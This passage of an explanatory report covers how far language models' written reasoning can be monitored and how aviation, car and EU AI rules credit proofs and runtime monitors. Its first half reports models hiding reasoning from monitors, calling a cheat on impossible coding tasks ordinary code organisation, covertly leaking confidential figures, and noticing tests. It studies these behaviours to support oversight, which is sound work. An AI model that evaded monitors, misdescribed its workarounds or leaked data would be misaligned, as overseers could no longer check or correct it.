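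People who can read the text also cannot tell from it how much reasoning happens outside it. Davies and Bearman describe a proposal by Greenblatt and colleagues for developers to report "opaque serial depth", the length of the longest computation a model can do without intermediate steps that people can interpret. A design with more layers, or one that runs the same layers repeatedly, has a greater depth even if its chain of thought looks unchanged. An outside expert could calculate this number from the architecture before the model is trained, which makes it the closest thing in this field to a property that engineers guarantee by design.

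Publication may give developers a reason to preserve monitorability, since each would know whether its competitors were doing the same. But in 2026 OpenAI disclosed that Astra was less monitorable and released the model despite a good deal of criticism.

### Does the text explain the computation?

The third condition is the most disputed. Barez and colleagues deny in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025) that such text can be taken as an explanation of how the model reached its answer. Davies and Bearman list three ways in which the text and the computation can differ, each of which needs its own test:

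- The model settles on an answer and then writes plausible reasons for it. Researchers can plant a hint that changes the answer and check whether the text mentions it.
- The model needs the extra tokens as room for computation, but their meaning has little to do with what it computes. Researchers can alter or remove parts of the text and see whether performance falls as expected.
- The wording carries a hidden code. Researchers can paraphrase the text, and if performance then drops, the exact words were doing some of the work.

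*When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025), however, argues that reasoning a model needs is hard to hide. A monitor needs only enough evidence to recognise a harmful plan, not a complete explanation of the model's computation. If a plan is too long for the model to work out internally, it has to appear in the text in some form.

OpenAI's results for Astra support both answers, depending on the task. In a set of health questions, extra information in the prompt changed the model's answers, but its chain of thought justified each answer on seemingly independent grounds, leaving the monitor little evidence of the influence. Such information can sway a model without a long calculation. But on problems that Astra could solve only by writing out its reasoning, a monitor with the full record always detected that reasoning, and OpenAI found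 no sign that the model could hide it in unrelated text.

The two positions are therefore compatible. Critics are right that a clean chain of thought does not show that the model behaved well, but some kinds of misbehaviour would still be hard to keep out of it, as defenders argue. For safety, it matters which harmful acts a given model can carry out without writing out its reasoning, and that depends on how capable the model is.

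### The decline in 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI published Astra's system card, a document on the model's abilities and risks. The card reported a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models. The table compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on two abilities that make monitoring harder. UK AISI's figures come from tests it ran for the card.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
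|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of mathematics problems solved without written reasoning, in human working time (UK AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Chains of thought that follow an instruction about their own form or content, at 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Samples that follow such an instruction (UK AISI) | 48% | 93% |

The first row gives the length of problem that the model solves half the time. UK AISI warned that the figure for Astra may be too high if some of the problems were in its training data, but other evidence supports it. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* used a broader set of tasks and estimated 8 minutes to an hour, with 15 to 40 minutes most likely. The researchers who made that estimate had earlier forecast that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 by the end of the decade. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*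 (2026), UK AISI's estimate had risen to about 40 minutes by December, compared with at most 6 for the models it had tested before Astra.

The other two rows measure controllability, which is how well a model follows instructions about how to write its reasoning. The instructions are mostly harmless, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain words. A model that can follow them could probably also keep incriminating remarks out of its reasoning, so a low score is reassuring. GPT-5.5 Thinking, an older model, scored only 1.7% on OpenAI's test. Control becomes harder as the text gets longer, even for Astra.

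A high controllability score is harder to interpret. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared controllability and monitorability across 12 models and found that the relationship depends on the instruction and the monitorability test. Controllability is best read as an early warning. However, when OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid detection, the model sometimes succeeded even against monitors with access to everything it did.

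Without such instructions, Astra was less monitorable than Sol mostly because it wrote less. Its chains of thought were shorter, and more of them were empty or nearly so. When OpenAI compared chains of thought of equal length, the gap in monitorability mostly closed for longer ones but remained on a few tests. Astra's wording was also less frank. On programming tasks with no honest solution, Sol tended to describe its trick as bypassing the constraint, while Astra often called it ordinary code organisation.

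Monitors that saw only Astra's actions did better than they had with Sol, but the reasons differed between tests, which a single average score would not show. On some tests the improvement was real, because Astra's final answers more often acknowledged the hint. On another, both models covertly leaked the same confidential figures, and Astra's score was higher because it concealed them less skilfully. Two other gains came from the monitor's mistakes about Sol, and one of these was mostly due to two missed cases.

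OpenAI released Astra because its other tests suggested the model was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. Those tests also depend partly on written reasoning. Astra's text showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Researchers can count this awareness only when the model writes it down, so if a later model wrote less, the percentage could fall even if the model recognised tests just as often.

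The trend is less clear at other developers. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Davies and Bearman, describes monitoring the company's newest model as "more challenging compared to past models". Google also found the model's reasoning "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation", and no easier to control than Gemini 3.1 Pro's at the same length. Anthropic reported slightly higher controllability for Claude Mythos 5.1 than for Claude Mythos Preview with the most effective prompt. Its audits have consistently found some unfaithful reasoning, but less in more powerful models.

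UK AISI, which tests models from several developers before release, warned in May that oversight was likely to erode, based on 25 interviews with experts (*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*). Seven months later, the institute's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported measurements showing that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

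### Is the decline a by-product of better models?

If developers caused the decline through a particular choice, they could reverse it. Press reports suggested that Astra uses a looped design, which runs the same layers several times and so fits more reasoning between tokens, but OpenAI has not confirmed this. OpenAI is fairly confident that neither architectural changes nor training that graded the chain of thought directly caused the rise in controllability. It also found that controllability increased during reinforcement learning, along with the model's ability to do without written reasoning.

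An unusual architecture does not necessarily make a model harder to monitor. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) applied Guan and colleagues' tests to a model that refines many words at once instead of writing them in order. DiffusionGemma was about as monitorable as the ordinary Gemma model, even though it wrote shorter chains of thought. The comparison leaves out one of the three kinds of test, because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved on the only public dataset for that kind.

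The decline may instead come from general progress, since a more capable model needs fewer written steps. It would then be hard to reverse, because every developer wants more capable models.

Models' growing ability to work without writing also weakens the most natural safety argument. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) outlines this argument, in which developers would have to show that a model cannot cause a catastrophe without its chain of thought, and that the chain of thought stays monitorable when the model does use it. The first claim is fairly easy to defend if the model can only solve four-minute problems without writing, but it needs much more evidence if the model can solve problems of 30 or 40 minutes. The figures for mathematics also may not carry over to sabotage or fraud.

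Developers might be able to restore lost monitorability through training. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that a training objective designed to improve monitorability did so in several settings, including for models that had lost some of it. The paper distinguishes three kinds of failure: the text may lack the relevant information, it may contain the information in a form that others cannot follow, or it may be clear but the monitor still misjudges it. A better monitor can fix the third and perhaps the second, but it cannot recover information missing from the text, so this training matters most for the first. Nobody yet knows whether the improvement survives further training or a model's attempts to get round it.

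### Reading activations instead

A monitor can also read a language model's internal activations, as the box monitors described earlier do for image classifiers. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations from labelled examples, such as honest and dishonest answers. A probe takes little computation and works even when the model writes nothing. OpenAI is investigating this method and "confessions", in which a model reports its own misconduct, as alternatives to reading the chain of thought.

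Engineers mostly have to train probes on staged examples of deception, because real cases of a model deliberately deceiving its developers are rare. A probe may then learn to recognise the staging instead of the deception. The monitor that learned to predict missed pedestrians lost most of its advantage on cartoons and bad weather, and a deception probe could similarly become less accurate in a new setting. A probe also detects only the kind of misbehaviour labelled in its training examples. Written reasoning can alert a reader to something that nobody thought to look for, and it gives an investigator an account to check after an incident. UK AISI concludes that other methods cannot yet fully replace written reasoning.

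## What do certification rules accept as evidence?

Certification rules mostly accept test results and records of how a team developed a system. The rules discussed here for aircraft, cars and high-risk AI do not require mathematical proofs about learned components, though aviation and car standards give credit for proofs. Monitoring is better established. Aviation standards have long given credit for runtime monitors, and the EU AI Act requires suppliers to monitor their high-risk systems after sale. The first aviation standard written for machine learning was still a draft in early December 2026.

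### Prescribed steps or required properties

DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, mainly requires an applicant to show that the development team followed prescribed steps. It assigns each program a level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. Level A has 71 objectives, such as reviewing the requirements and tracing them to the code, and level D has 26. Meeting the objectives does not establish any particular failure rate. Authorities accept this evidence partly because, as explained earlier, testing cannot establish failure rates as low as aviation requires.

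Property-based certification requires the finished product itself to have certain properties, so a proof that it has them is direct evidence. In process-based certification, a proof counts only if it meets one of the prescribed objectives.

### Why full code coverage says little about a network

At level A, DO-178C requires tests that exercise both outcomes of every decision in the code and show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. In the code for a ReLU network, the main decision is whether a sum is negative, so one input that makes some ReLUs active and others inactive covers both outcomes. If somebody replaced all 13,000 numbers in an ACAS Xu network with random ones, the same tests would almost certainly still reach full coverage. Tracing doesn't help either, because no single weight corresponds to a requirement, as explained in the first section.

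### What a proof can replace under DO-333

DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, lets applicants replace some reviews and tests with mathematical analysis. The notation must have a precise meaning, and the applicant must justify that the method is sound and that its assumptions hold. An applicant who uses a neural network verifier would therefore have to account for the rounding errors described earlier. Applicants must still run some tests on the real computer.

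DO-333 also allows formal analysis to replace code coverage, but only if the requirements are complete, meaning they define the right output under all input conditions. The ACAS Xu tables come close, because every entry contains advice. Nobody can write such requirements for a network that processes camera images. An applicant could still prove individual properties of such a network, but would have to cover the rest of its behaviour by other means.

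Engineers must also be able to trust the verifier. Under DO-178C, a tool needs its own qualification if people rely on its output without checking it. In a paper for Asian and Pacific authorities, the European Union's aviation regulator similarly proposes that an AI tool may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output (EASA, 2026). This favours verifiers that produce checkable proofs, because engineers could qualify a small proof checker instead of the large verifier or an AI that writes the proofs.

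### How a monitor can lower the required level

If a monitor catches a program's wrong outputs and shuts the program off, DO-178C requires the program to meet only the software level that fits the remaining hazard, the loss of its function. The monitor must meet the stricter level that fits the hazard of wrong outputs. It must also detect the relevant faults under all necessary conditions and must not fail from the same cause as the program.

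A wrong output from a runway detector could cause a crash on approach, but losing the detector might be only a minor hazard if the pilot can safely climb away. A monitor that catches enough of the detector's errors could then greatly reduce the evidence needed for its network. The monitors tested on real perception networks are far from good enough. The three that Dario and colleagues combined on a runway detector caught about half of its errors.

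ASTM F3269, the standard for unmanned aircraft described earlier, builds its whole case on a monitor of this kind and a trusted fallback.

### Intent, correctness and innocuity

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA are considering an alternative, based on three "overarching properties", for software that existing standards do not suit. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) applies these properties to a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line after touchdown. The FAA sponsored the report, but it is not FAA policy.

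| Property | What the applicant has to show | Main evidence for a network |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The written requirements correctly and completely express what people want | Review of the requirements and of the training data |
| Correctness | The product meets those requirements under foreseeable operating conditions | Tests on separate data, and proofs where available |
| Innocuity | Anything in the product that the requirements did not call for has no unacceptable effect | Analysis of possible failures, with a safeguard against each |

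The system has three cameras. A filter rejects unusual images from each camera, and a network estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line. The flight management system combines the three results and steers. A wrong output or a complete loss of steering could be catastrophic, so the system falls under level A.

The public network that Paul and colleagues chose reads images of only 8 by 16 pixels. Its creators kept it this small so they could examine it with Marabou, a successor to Reluplex. They trained it on 179,327 images from a flight simulator, all showing one runway. Its average squared error, summed over both outputs, was between 2.7 and 3.7 in three daytime conditions and 15.7 at night.

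Proofs fall under correctness. For example, an engineer might prove that small brightness changes barely affect the estimated heading and link this result to a requirement. The report's sample requirements are too vague for that, since they specify that the network must compute the heading but not how large an error is acceptable.

Innocuity is the hardest property to show because nobody can identify the parts of a network that no requirement calls for. Paul and colleagues instead list the ways the component could fail and require a safeguard against each, either in the component or downstream of it. They accept that the network may be wrong even on a normal image and that something downstream may have to catch the error, so monitoring becomes part of the safety argument. The argument depends on the list being complete, which they concede is hard to prove.

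Their example of a downstream safeguard is an alarm that goes off when all three estimates disagree for ten cycles in a row. It has three weaknesses:

- If the three units run the same network, they may all make the same mistake at night, and the alarm stays silent.
- The delay depends on the cycle time. At ten cycles a second it is one second. At one cycle a second, the rate at which the training images were taken, an aircraft rolling at 30 metres per second would cover 300 metres first.
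- The alarm only announces the failure. A pilot can take over the steering, but the version without a pilot needs a fallback that the requirement does not mention.

### What EASA asks under learning assurance

EASA keeps the process-based approach and adds steps for data and training, which it calls learning assurance. Conventional development follows a V, from requirements down to code and back up through testing. MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the report of a research project for EASA, describes a W-shaped version, in which the team verifies the trained model, converts it into the form that will run on the aircraft, and verifies it again.

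EASA asks for evidence that the data represent the operational design domain, that the model works on new inputs, and that it is robust. It also asks how the operator will detect declining performance, changes in the data and unexpected behaviour after deployment. The amount of evidence it asks for depends on the risk and on how much people rely on the system. EASA distinguishes AI that assists people (level 1), AI that cooperates with them and acts under their oversight (level 2), and advanced automation with little or no human intervention (level 3).

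Some of this evidence is difficult to produce. The MLEAP Consortium searched more than 80 references for ways to assess whether a dataset is complete and representative, and tested the most promising. None measured these qualities directly, and all needed expert interpretation. The consortium also warned that some mathematical measures used in generalisation bounds get worse as models get better at handling new data.

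EASA explored proofs in ForMuLA, a joint project with the equipment maker Collins Aerospace that reported in April 2023. The test case was a neural network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last. According to EASA, formal methods and supporting statistics provided concrete evidence about the model's stability, robustness and intended behaviour, and about the quality of its data. They could therefore help meet several of the agency's objectives for machine learning.

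The bearing estimator was a favourable case because engineers know some of the rules it should obey, and maintenance crews use its output on the ground, where there is time to check it. EASA concluded that the tools needed further development before they could handle models with many inputs. The tools have improved since then. In 2026, the winner of the verification competition settled all 62 problems in the benchmark on the remaining life of aircraft parts, which concerns the same kind of network.

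### Aviation rules still in draft

The new standard for machine learning is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. SAE International and EUROCAE, which are writing it, received about 1,800 comments in a first ballot. Their August 2025 presentation, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, gave a target date of June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting documents on use cases and reinforcement learning are due in June 2027.

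The 2025 draft covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It also excludes any component whose failure would be worse than "major" (level C), so the runway system that Paul and colleagues studied would be out of scope. The committee describes its approach as performance-based, meaning that the team sets thresholds and acceptable errors at the system level and the model must meet them to qualify. Neither formal proof nor runtime monitoring appears in the committee's summary of how the draft addresses safety.

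The limit at level C makes sense statistically. Official guidance for large aircraft allows a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours. By the testing formula given earlier, 300,000 hours without a failure would support that rate with 95% confidence. The same formula gave 3 billion hours for catastrophic failures.

EASA is also writing binding rules. In November 2025 it published a first proposal in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems at levels 1 and 2. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that comments had closed in March and that EASA had yet to respond to them. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to individual areas of aviation.

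Separately, EASA (2026) released a third issue of its guidance for comment in June, expanding it to cover reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and level 3 systems. According to its AI roadmap, EASA was already applying earlier issues to certification projects before any rule was final, through special conditions, which are requirements written for a single product.

### Cars

Car makers use three standards that address different causes of harm. If a car hits a pedestrian because a memory fault corrupted its detector's output, the failure falls under ISO 26262, which covers faults in electronics and software. If every part worked as designed but the detector did not recognise a pedestrian in dark clothing, the failure falls under ISO 21448, which covers the limits of the intended function. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance on AI components.

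ISO 26262 is largely process-based and has four levels, A to D, with D the strictest. It recommends formal verification of software units at levels C and D, as one method among several. It also gives credit for monitoring, because a team can split a strict requirement between two sufficiently independent elements and develop each to a lower level.

Under ISO 21448, engineers look for hazardous situations, reduce the risk in the known ones, and use driving and simulation to argue that few unknown ones remain. The driving and simulation results are statistical evidence, with the limits described earlier. Manufacturers must also watch for new hazards after the cars go on sale.

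ISO/PAS 8800 states, in a passage quoted by Critical Systems Labs, that it is "not possible to provide detailed requirements" on the process or the product that would make the remaining risk acceptably low, so each project has to build its own safety argument. A proof or a monitor can support that argument, but how much it counts depends on the assessor.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act applies its strictest duties to systems it classes as high-risk. Examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include software that sorts job applications and AI-based safety components in robot-assisted surgery. Cars and aircraft stay under their own safety laws, which must take the Act's requirements into account.

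The main duties that concern evidence and monitoring are these:

- **Logging.** The system must automatically record events throughout its life, so that people can trace risky situations. Providers and users must normally keep the logs under their control for at least six months.
- **Accuracy.** The system must be accurate enough for its purpose, and its instructions must state the accuracy and how the provider measured it.
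- **Robustness.** The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. The Act mentions backups and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this.
- **Human oversight.** The people in charge must be able to notice anomalies, disregard the output and stop the system.
- **Monitoring after sale.** The provider must collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life, and report serious incidents.

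The Act does not mention mathematical proof, set numerical thresholds for accuracy or robustness, or require an automatic alarm for wrong outputs. Monitoring after sale does not replace such an alarm, because it detects mistakes only after they happen. For example, it can show in March that a scanner missed tumours in January. A provider could comply with the logging duty without recording anything that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, but the human overseer would then have little basis for judging the outputs.

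Harmonised standards are supposed to make these duties precise, and a provider that follows them is legally presumed to comply. The European standards bodies were originally due to deliver them in April 2025. According to CMS, delays to standards and guidance were among the EU's reasons for postponing the duties. National Law Review reports that the amending regulation, known as the AI Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists guidance the Commission still has to issue, including on risk management and quality management.

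A standard could give proofs a clearer role. A draft international specification on verifying AI, ISO/IEC DTS 42119-3, describes theorem proving and model checking among its methods. Providers could still choose testing instead.

The table compares how the different rules treat proofs and monitors.

| Rules | Mathematical proof | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C with DO-333 | Credited in place of some reviews and tests | Credited; can lower the level of the monitored software |
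| Overarching properties | Credited, mainly under correctness | Required where nothing else prevents a failure |
| EASA guidance on AI | Credited for some objectives | Expected in operation |
| ED-324/ARP6983, 2025 draft | Not in the committee's safety summary | Not in the committee's safety summary |
| ISO 26262 | Recommended at the two strictest levels | Credited as a safety mechanism |
| ISO 21448 | No special role | Required after release; runtime monitors are one possible safeguard |
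| ISO/PAS 8800 | Possible support for the safety argument | Possible support for the safety argument |
| EU AI Act | Ignored | Logs, human oversight and monitoring after sale required; automatic alarms not required |

### Approvals so far

Medical regulators approved learned components before aviation regulators did. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without needing a doctor to interpret them. The evidence was a trial with 900 patients at ten clinics. The software detected about 87% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90% of the rest.

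The software was accepted without a proof, although it missed roughly one sick patient in eight. The FDA could accept this because the software rejects poor-quality photographs, specialists examine patients who test positive, and many of the patients it screens would otherwise not be screened at all. In a landing system, there is no later opportunity to correct an undetected error.

The best-known candidate for approval in aviation is a camera system from the Swiss company Daedalean that warns pilots of small aircraft about other traffic. Warwick reported in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* that the company expected approval by early 2025. Dubois predicted in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that EASA's first applications would be a system that warns of runway overruns, followed by traffic detection. EASA's September 2026 paper lists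 no approved system and describes cockpit assistance as an area where people are exploring AI.

The evidence behind such applications appears to be mainly data. In an interview with Scerri, Bas Gouverneur described dividing the world into regions and flying aircraft across them to collect images, following guidance developed with EASA and the FAA. A traffic detector is a sensible first product because a pilot who gets no warning is no worse off than without the detector, as long as the pilot keeps looking out of the window.

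### Should certifiers wait for provable systems?

Some engineers see no need for special treatment for AI. One expert quoted in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* would judge each feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, because pilots care that it works and will "alert them if it fails", not whether it is a neural network. Another says the FAA prefers to work incrementally, learning from concrete cases instead of trying to cover every possibility in advance.

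Good arguments support this view. Authorities have never required a full proof of conventional software, so demanding one from every network would hold learned systems to a higher standard. A full proof is impossible for tasks such as recognising pedestrians, because nobody can write the specification. Waiting for one would also delay safety benefits. EASA notes that some AI applications reduce existing risks or allow safety improvements that conventional methods cannot achieve.

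But people can judge a system by its behaviour only if they can observe enough of that behaviour. Tests alone were never sufficient for conventional software at level A, so DO-178C also requires a readable design that assessors can trace to requirements. A neural network lacks such a design, so assessors need some other evidence. An alert whenever the network fails would help most, but current monitors cannot reliably provide one. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year study that ended in 2024, still found uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

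The draft aviation standard takes a middle position by accepting measured performance up to level C and nothing above that level. This limit is stricter than necessary for a function like ACAS Xu, where a table defines the right answers and engineers can prove that a component agrees with it. Allowing higher levels for components with a complete specification and a proof would give applicants a reason to build them. The FAA and EASA have not yet settled on a common approach, and Bezzecchi and colleagues describe their emerging frameworks as complementary but different.

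### When the model changes

After a change to conventional software, engineers work out which parts it affects and repeat the checks on those. Retraining can change every weight in a network at once, so they cannot confine the checks to one part. Guarantees by design and safety proofs that rest only on a monitor and fallback survive, as earlier sections explained, but other evidence needs renewing:

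- Engineers have to prove properties again for the new weights, but this may be cheap. At the competition's limit of 116 seconds each, all 186 ACAS Xu problems would take at most six hours.
- Test results no longer apply, and the old test set may be spoiled. Paul and colleagues insist on keeping the data for development and for qualification apart. Once a team retrains a network to fix its errors on the qualification images, those images have become development data.
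- A monitor that relies on the network's internal activations needs new limits, because the activations change with the weights.

The simplest rule is to allow no learning in service, as the draft aviation standard does. A new version must then be assessed as a change to the product. The AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which excludes changes that the provider planned and had assessed in advance. Most high-risk systems already on the market when the new duties start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, which gives providers a reason to put off improvements.

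The FDA also lets manufacturers agree on changes in advance. A company might plan to retrain its software every three months and release a new version only if it passes a fixed test. This saves time, but repeated testing again makes it more likely that a bad version will pass. If each bad version has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 14 passes is 51%.
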